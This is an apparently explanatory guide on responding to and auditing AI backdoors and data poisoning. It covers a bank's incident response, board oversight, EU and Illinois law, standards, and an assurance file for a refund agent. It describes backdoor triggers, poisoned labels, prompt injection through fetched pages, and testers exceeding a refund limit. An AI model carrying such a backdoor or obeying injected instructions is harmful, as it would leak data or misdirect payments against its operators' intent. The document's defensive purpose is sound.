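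Containment comes first because it doesn't depend on the cause. Matsuoka advises revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping synchronisation between agents, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. If the suspect system were the fraud screener, the bank would have to fall back on older rules and manual checks, which would delay some payments.

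Before anyone restarts or rebuilds the system, the team copies the evidence: the weights, adapters, tokenizer, chat template, prompts, plug-ins, stored memories, document index and logs. Recording a hash of each copy lets the team show later that nobody has altered it.

The team can then replay the logged conversation in an isolated environment with fake credentials, repeating the test several times because the agent's output varies. If the upload stops when they remove a fetched web page, the page probably contained an injection. If it continues, they can replace the chat template, the adapter and the model with trusted copies, one at a time. The replay must include the original date and instructions, because a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* wouldn't activate without them.

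Suppose the upload stops only when the team replaces the adapter. They then search the bank's inventory for that adapter's hash and for every model derived from it, including compressed copies, which have different hashes. They also search the tool logs for the same address, because the blocked upload may not have been the first.

The bank next returns to a known clean version, which may be older than the previous one. If a contractor began adding false records in March and the bank retrains monthly, the April and May models may both be compromised, so the bank would need February's. An older screener will miss newer kinds of fraud, so the bank may have to add manual rules for a while. It must also rebuild the agent's memories and document index from trusted records, because an instruction planted in the old ones could compromise the agent again.

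To trace the data, the bank works back from the bad adapter to its training dataset, and then to whoever added or changed the records. If the contractor is responsible, the bank should probably discard everything they supplied, because finding 15 bad records doesn't rule out more. It then retrains from the last clean version. If the adapter came from a supplier, the bank can only replace it and ask the supplier to investigate.

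The bank should tell the supplier early, since the supplier's other customers may be running the same files. It may also have to notify regulators and the bank customers whose data leaked or whose payments went wrong. The bank should involve its lawyers from the first day, because some deadlines can start when it learns of a breach.

Before putting the repaired agent back into service, the team reruns the ordinary tests and tests the agent against the logged attack and variations on its trigger. The team also replaces every password and key the old agent could reach, and restores permissions gradually.

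Some repairs are much simpler. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official Amazon coding extension. Amazon Web Services revoked the token, removed the instruction and released a new version. Only a syntax error had kept the instruction from running.

The investigation depends on records that the bank can't create afterwards:

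| Question during the response | Record needed beforehand | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was running? | A dated deployment log with hashes of every component | The team can't tell which files to examine |
| What did the agent see and do? | Complete inputs and tool calls, stored outside its reach | Replay fails, and earlier thefts stay hidden |
| What could it reach? | A history of its permissions and credentials | The bank has to assume the worst and replace everything |
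| Where else is the component in use? | A bill of materials for each system | Teams search by hand and may miss copies |
| Which version is clean? | Old models, with the data and code behind each | The bank may restore another compromised model |
| Who changed the data? | A provenance record for each batch | The bank may retrain on the same poison |
| Whom did it affect? | A link from each decision or action to a customer | The bank must notify everyone or guess |

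OWASP recommends deployment tools that support rollback, but a saved model is of little use if the software that runs it has changed. The bank can check whether an old version still works by restoring it on a test machine, and can time the process.

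## What boards and independent auditors can ask for

Keeping old model versions, complete logs and data records costs money long before an incident makes them useful, so someone above the security team has to insist on it, which in most companies means the board of directors. Directors need to recognise a poor answer even if they don't understand how a trigger scan works, and many boards are not well prepared. The US National Association of Corporate Directors' *Director’s Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) reports that AI is now a routine agenda item for 62% of public-company boards, more than twice the share in 2023, but few boards have assessed the risks or given a committee responsibility for them. *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, also reports that only a minority of boards have formal frameworks or clear measures for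 overseeing AI.

Managers may be no better able to assess the security risks of their AI systems. In 2024, consultants working for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology interviewed five companies in insurance, banking and media. Some were unaware of the risks, and the others knew about them but lacked the staff to assess them. The sample is tiny and the interviews are now old.

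### Who does what

The board sets the limits. For example, a bank's directors might decide that no AI system should be able to lose more than £500,000 before a person or a separate program stops it. They can set that limit without knowing what a backdoor is, and everyone else can then design systems to meet it. The board also decides what evidence it wants to see and how often.

Management is responsible for the controls, and one named executive should answer for each system, fund its protection and accept the remaining risk in writing. The security team checks hashes, runs scans and watches the logs day to day. Internal auditors check whether the controls work and report to the board's audit committee rather than to the executive, who has an interest in the result. External auditors are useful when the company lacks the skills or when customers and regulators need to rely on the findings.

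The separation matters because an honest team can still mislead the board. Suppose the bank's fraud team hires the labelling contractor, trains the screener and reports its accuracy to the board. If the contractor has poisoned the labels, the team will still report an accuracy of about 99%. An auditor who checks the original payments and customers' theft reports has some chance of noticing the poisoning.

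NACD's handbook similarly has management translate technical data into business terms and the board challenge it. The handbook suggests a two-page risk report at every board meeting, an update within 24 hours of deciding an incident is material, and a longer session each quarter. Its AI discussion guide includes a question about whether the company has hardened its systems against data poisoning and how it tests, certifies and monitors them.

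That is the right question, but the handbook's sample metrics won't answer it. They include the share of critical systems with multi-factor login (target above 98%), the share of serious vulnerabilities left open for more than 30 days (below 5%) and the share of staff who click on a test phishing email (below 2%). None of the metrics concerns training data or models, so a company could meet every target while running a backdoored screener.

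An earlier NACD article, *How AI Impacts Board Readiness for Oversight of Cybersecurity and AI Risks* (Touhill, Kenyon and Sanna, 2025), advises boards to have someone verify that suppliers have the rights to their data and keep it secure. It also recommends that suppliers disclose which AI models they build into their products, and that boards hire an independent technical adviser. The adviser will be more independent if they don't also sell the controls they recommend.

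Banks have further duties under financial supervision. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published principles on model risk in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It expects the board to decide how much model risk the bank will accept, and people independent of the developers to validate each model. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made the management body of a financial firm ultimately responsible for technology risk. Both regimes are broad enough to cover a poisoned model, but neither prescribes a test for poisoning.

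The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, assumes that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record where and when they got public training data, so that they can check whether a newly reported attack affected them. It also recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills.

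### What the law requires

| Rule | Whom it binds | Most relevant duty | Outside check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | None for most stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Governance of training, validation and test data | As above | As above |
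| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model | The EU's AI Office may evaluate the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published framework for catastrophic risk, including the security of unreleased weights | Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 |

Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. High-risk systems are those for listed uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI inside products that already need safety approval. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion (inputs designed to cause mistakes), confidentiality attacks and model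 flaws, but that the protection only has to suit the risks and circumstances.

Article 15 sets no threshold for compliance. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and argue that providers need harmonised standards, benchmarks and agreed measurement methods. Until those exist, a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a scanner that catches most backdoors of one type is enough. The general duty also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a labelling contractor who has permission to edit labels, though presumably not to falsify them. However, the specific mention of data poisoning doesn't exclude insiders.

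Article 10 is more about data quality than security. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data governance that covers the origin of the data and steps such as labelling and cleaning. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". (The Commission's summary omits that qualification, which makes the duty sound absolute.) The article doesn't mention poisoning. It requires measures to detect and prevent bias, but a provider could meet that duty without looking for tampering. Still, the records it requires are largely those an investigator would need.

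Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The bank's fraud screener would probably fall outside both articles even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but leaves out detecting financial fraud. If the bank trained a similar model to decide who gets a loan, it would have to comply with both.

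Most providers of stand-alone systems will assess themselves, because under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, every category on the high-risk list except biometrics uses internal control, which involves no outside assessor. When an outside body does assess a system, it follows the Commission's *Annex VII* and examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It may also examine training data and, if other means have failed, the model itself.

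Illinois is the first US state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. A bank that fine-tunes somebody else's model is very unlikely to be covered. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

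The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published in redacted form, but it may restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois's AI safety law requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the law.

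Two of the law's provisions come closest to addressing model tampering. The developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, and an unauthorised change to the weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The law does not require developers to trace or screen training data. A developer could choose to treat poisoning as a route to catastrophic risk and cover it in the framework, which would give the auditor something to check.

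### What the standards cover

Companies that the law doesn't apply to may adopt a standard voluntarily, or because a customer demands it. A board should find out what a certificate covers before relying on it.

| Standard | Type | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system standard that outside bodies can certify | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and controls that include data provenance | Whether a particular model has a backdoor |
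| ETSI EN 304 223 | List of security requirements for AI models and systems | Checkable duties on supply chain, data records and testing | How well a test must perform |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | Voluntary guidance, with no certificate | A catalogue of risks, including data poisoning, and possible actions | Which actions are enough |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI (preliminary draft, December 2025) | Voluntary guidance, with no certificate | Links AI risks to the security framework that many companies already use | Which actions are enough |

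ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to a management process. An auditor might confirm that the bank has a procedure for approving datasets and follows it, within the part of the business the certificate covers. A supplier can have a valid certificate that doesn't cover the product it is selling, so the bank should read the certificate's scope first.

ETSI, a European standards body, built its standard on the UK code. The standard specifies controls and requires developers to test their systems, but an assessor can mark that requirement as met whether the testing took two days or two months. NIST's profiles organise the work but leave the choice of controls to the company.

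In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, written soon after the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, Alistair Sackley of the University of Southampton complained that safety audits examine a model's outputs and neglect its training inputs. Sackley also pointed out that the UK has no standard or certificate for a trusted training dataset. The UK code helpfully calls for records but doesn't define when a dataset deserves trust. It is hard to see how any certificate could, because so much poison looks like ordinary text. It would be feasible to certify only that every record in the dataset has a known source and that nobody changed it after approval.

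### Indicators worth tracking

Percentages can mislead boards here because a small number of records can do the damage. Each indicator below therefore needs a definition that the team can't quietly relax.

**Share of training data with verified provenance.** A record should count as verified only if someone can check its source, collection date and later changes. The report should also give the number of unverified records and name their sources, because a high share can still leave enough of them for an attack. If the bank's screener learned from 400,000 records and 396,000 meet this standard, the share is 99%, but the other 4,000 are far more than the 15 that reliably planted a backdoor in one of Lelle's adapters.

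An auditor can test the claim by tracing a random sample. If all 300 sampled records can be verified, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the set is unverifiable, which is again up to 4,000 records. Sampling can show that the record-keeping generally works, but it can't rule out a small attack.

Boards and auditors can ask for the **share of models with a tested rollback**, counting a model only if somebody has restored a saved older copy and run the ordinary tests on it. Suppose the bank has 40 models in service, keeps old copies of 34, and has successfully restored 12 in the past year. The indicator is 30%, though a manager might be tempted to report 85%, the share with saved copies.

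Boards and auditors can ask how long the team takes to trace a data item. An auditor picks training records at random and asks the team to identify where each one came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it. If the team traces 17 of 20 records in a median of three hours and never traces the other three, the report should include both results. If it left out the failures, the median could improve as record-keeping got worse, because the hardest items to trace would no longer be counted.

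Boards can ask for the **share of planted test records caught**. Internal auditors can measure this by adding marked records to the data before screening. If the controls catch 17 of 20, measured recall on that kind of record is 85%, but with so few tests the true figure could be between about 62% and 97%. The auditors need to keep the hashes of all 20 so that the team can remove them before training and the test doesn't poison the model.

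Boards and auditors can ask for the **share of sensitive actions that pass through an outside check**. This should be 100% for payments, data exports and deletions. At 99.9%, an agent that takes 50,000 such actions a year takes 50 without the check, and an attacker needs to find only one way around it.

The trend in these figures is usually more informative than any single value. A sudden fall in verified provenance, for example, may mean a team has started using a new data supplier without telling anyone.

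### Questions for the board

The questions below work for models that a company builds and for those it buys.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the evidence does not prove | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from, and who could change it? | Provenance records, plus an auditor's trace of a random sample | That the records are true or free of poison | Nobody can identify the source of data already used in training |
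| Are we running the model we approved? | A comparison of hashes for every component, done by someone outside the deployment team | That the approved model was clean | Any mismatch that the team can't explain the same day |
| Who tested it for backdoors, and for which ones? | An independent report with the attacks tested, recall, false positive rate and counting rules | That no other kind of backdoor exists | The supplier won't name the attacks, or a suspected trigger works repeatedly |
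| What is the most it could do if an attacker controlled it? | A list of permissions and a test in which someone tries to exceed them | That the model is sound, or that losses within the limit won't happen | The possible loss exceeds the board's limit, or an action bypasses the check |
| How soon would we notice? | Results of exercises with planted incidents | That monitoring would catch a different attack | Staff miss a planted incident, or alerts go unread |
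| Could we withdraw it or go back to an older version? | A dated exercise, with the time it took | That the older version is clean | The exercise fails, or every saved version came after the suspected poisoning |
| Would our suppliers tell us about a compromise? | Contract terms on notice, records and testing, with working contact details | That the supplier would detect one | A critical supplier refuses all of these terms |
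| Who accepted the remaining risk? | A signed decision that lists the gaps and has an expiry date | That the risk is small | The decision has expired, or nobody will sign it |

A hash mismatch should always go to the executive who owns the system and to the security team, who follow the incident plan. It should also go to the board if the possible harm exceeds the board's limit, or if management wants to keep the system running while the mismatch is unexplained. A scanner alert alone rarely belongs in a board paper, because most such alerts can be false when compromised models are rare.

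### An assurance file for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. It downloads an open-weight chat model with 8 billion weights and trains an adapter on 12,000 conversations, 9,000 from its own support log and 3,000 written by a contractor. The board has set a limit of £25,000 on the loss from any single AI failure. The system probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so the shop prepares its assurance file for its own protection. The figures are invented.

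An assurance file starts with claims that someone could prove wrong. "The agent is secure" isn't one, because no test could settle it.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the approved files | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template match the developer's; the adapter's hash matches the shop's build record | The developer hasn't published its training data, and a backdoored base model would match too |
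| The shop can trace every fine-tuning record | All 9,000 log entries link to a conversation; all 3,000 contractor records link to a named writer | Customers wrote half of each log entry, and some customers are fraudsters; staff rechecked only 10% of the contractor's work |
| Testers found no phrase that unlocks refunds | Outside testers put 200 phrases in front of 100 requests that the agent should refuse | The real trigger may not resemble any of the 200 |
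| The agent can't refund more than £4,000 a day | A separate refund program enforces the limit; testers tried to break it | Fraud below the limit remains possible |
| The agent can see only the current customer's orders | The order database rejected all 500 attempts to read other accounts | The agent could still give a customer false information |
| Staff can withdraw the agent quickly | They switched it off and took over its conversations within 12 minutes in an exercise | Staff can handle only 60% of the usual volume |

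In the third row, the agent wrongly granted 2 of the 100 refunds without any added phrase. The worst phrase raised this to 7, but the testers tried 200 phrases, and at a 2% error rate chance alone would produce a highest score of about 7. When they repeated that phrase on 1,000 new requests, the agent granted 21, so the phrase apparently has no effect. This is reasonable evidence that those 200 phrases and their close variants don't make the agent grant more refunds wrongly.

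The test of the refund program was the most useful. The testers assumed the model might send any command, so they replaced it and sent whatever refund commands they liked. The program rejected refunds to any card other than the one that paid for the order, and refunds larger than the price. But the agent ran on two servers, and each kept its own daily total, so the testers got £8,000 out in a day.

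The finance team checks refunds on working days, so over a long weekend a fraud could run for four days before anyone noticed. At £8,000 a day, the loss would be £32,000, above the board's limit. The shop moved the total to a shared database, and the testers confirmed that the daily limit of £4,000 now held, which reduced the greatest possible loss over the same weekend to £16,000.

Before release, the head of customer service, who owns the system, asks for a recheck of all the contractor's conversations that end in a refund, because the 10% recheck of the contractor's records could easily have missed a small attack. There are only 600 of these conversations, so at three minutes each, staff can recheck them all in 30 hours.

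If the recheck finds nothing, the decision might read:

1. Release the agent for 90 days, with refunds of up to £50 each and £4,000 a day in total.
2. Send larger refunds to a member of staff.
3. Do not retrain on live conversations until new data goes through quarantine.
4. Reopen the file if anyone changes the base model, adapter, chat template, tools or limits.

The head of customer service signs it, with a list of the gaps attached. Internal auditors rerun a few of the tests to confirm that the results are genuine. The board doesn't need to approve this agent individually, because its worst credible loss is £16,000, which is below the £25,000 limit.

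Nothing in the file establishes that the base model is free of backdoors, so the case for release rests mainly on the refund program, which limits the harm the agent could do. If the shop wanted the agent to send any amount to any bank account, release should be refused, even though the evidence about the model would be the same. Without a way to limit the harm, the shop would need evidence about the model that nobody can currently supply.

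### Do audits become paperwork?

Critics of AI audits have a good case. Most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU will have no outside assessor, and any assessor involved will start with documents. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework, chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. If the framework doesn't mention poisoned data, the developer can pass the audit without checking for it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

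Certificates can also do harm by discouraging further questions. A busy buyer who sees one may not ask what it covers, and a supplier that has paid for one has little reason to volunteer its limits. Preparing documents for the auditor also takes staff time that might have gone to rechecking labels.

A false statement carries more risk when someone independent may check it. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), presents the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair but incomplete, because the auditor verifies compliance with the statute and the developer's internal controls. Verifying the model would require tests that the law doesn't prescribe.

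There is a stronger case for independent testing than for auditing documents. Microsoft's trigger scanner did worse in an independent test than in its developers' own, and an attacker trained for the purpose nearly always succeeded against a model that had resisted every injection attack on a standard list. The first results were reported honestly in both cases, but testing under different conditions exposed a weakness. An auditor who only confirmed that the first tests had taken place would have missed that weakness.

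Useful testing depends on access. An auditor who can only send prompts can measure ordinary failures and try guessed triggers. One who also has the weights can run trigger-recovery scans and check the computational graph. Auditors need the training data and its records to look for poison at the source, and the build system to verify that the supplier made the released model from that data. A supplier may fairly object that each outsider with such access could steal or alter something. On-site review, read-only copies and logged sessions reduce that risk, and the Illinois law allows comparable restrictions. It also allows a ban on taking notes, which seems likely to make the audit worse.

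Even with full access, an auditor couldn't justify saying that a model has no backdoor, because no test can find every kind. An audit report should therefore list each finding separately, since a single grade would hide the differences between them. For example, the auditor might conclude that the data records in a sample of 300 were accurate, that a hostile tester did not get past the refund limit, and that scans found no fixed triggers of the types tested.

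A customer's access is mostly settled before the purchase. Anyone can scan an open-weight model, though its developer may refuse to reveal the training data. A customer of a closed model has only the interface and whatever the contract provides. While the supplier still wants the sale, the bank is best placed to ask for data records, independent test results, prompt notice of a compromise and a right to test.
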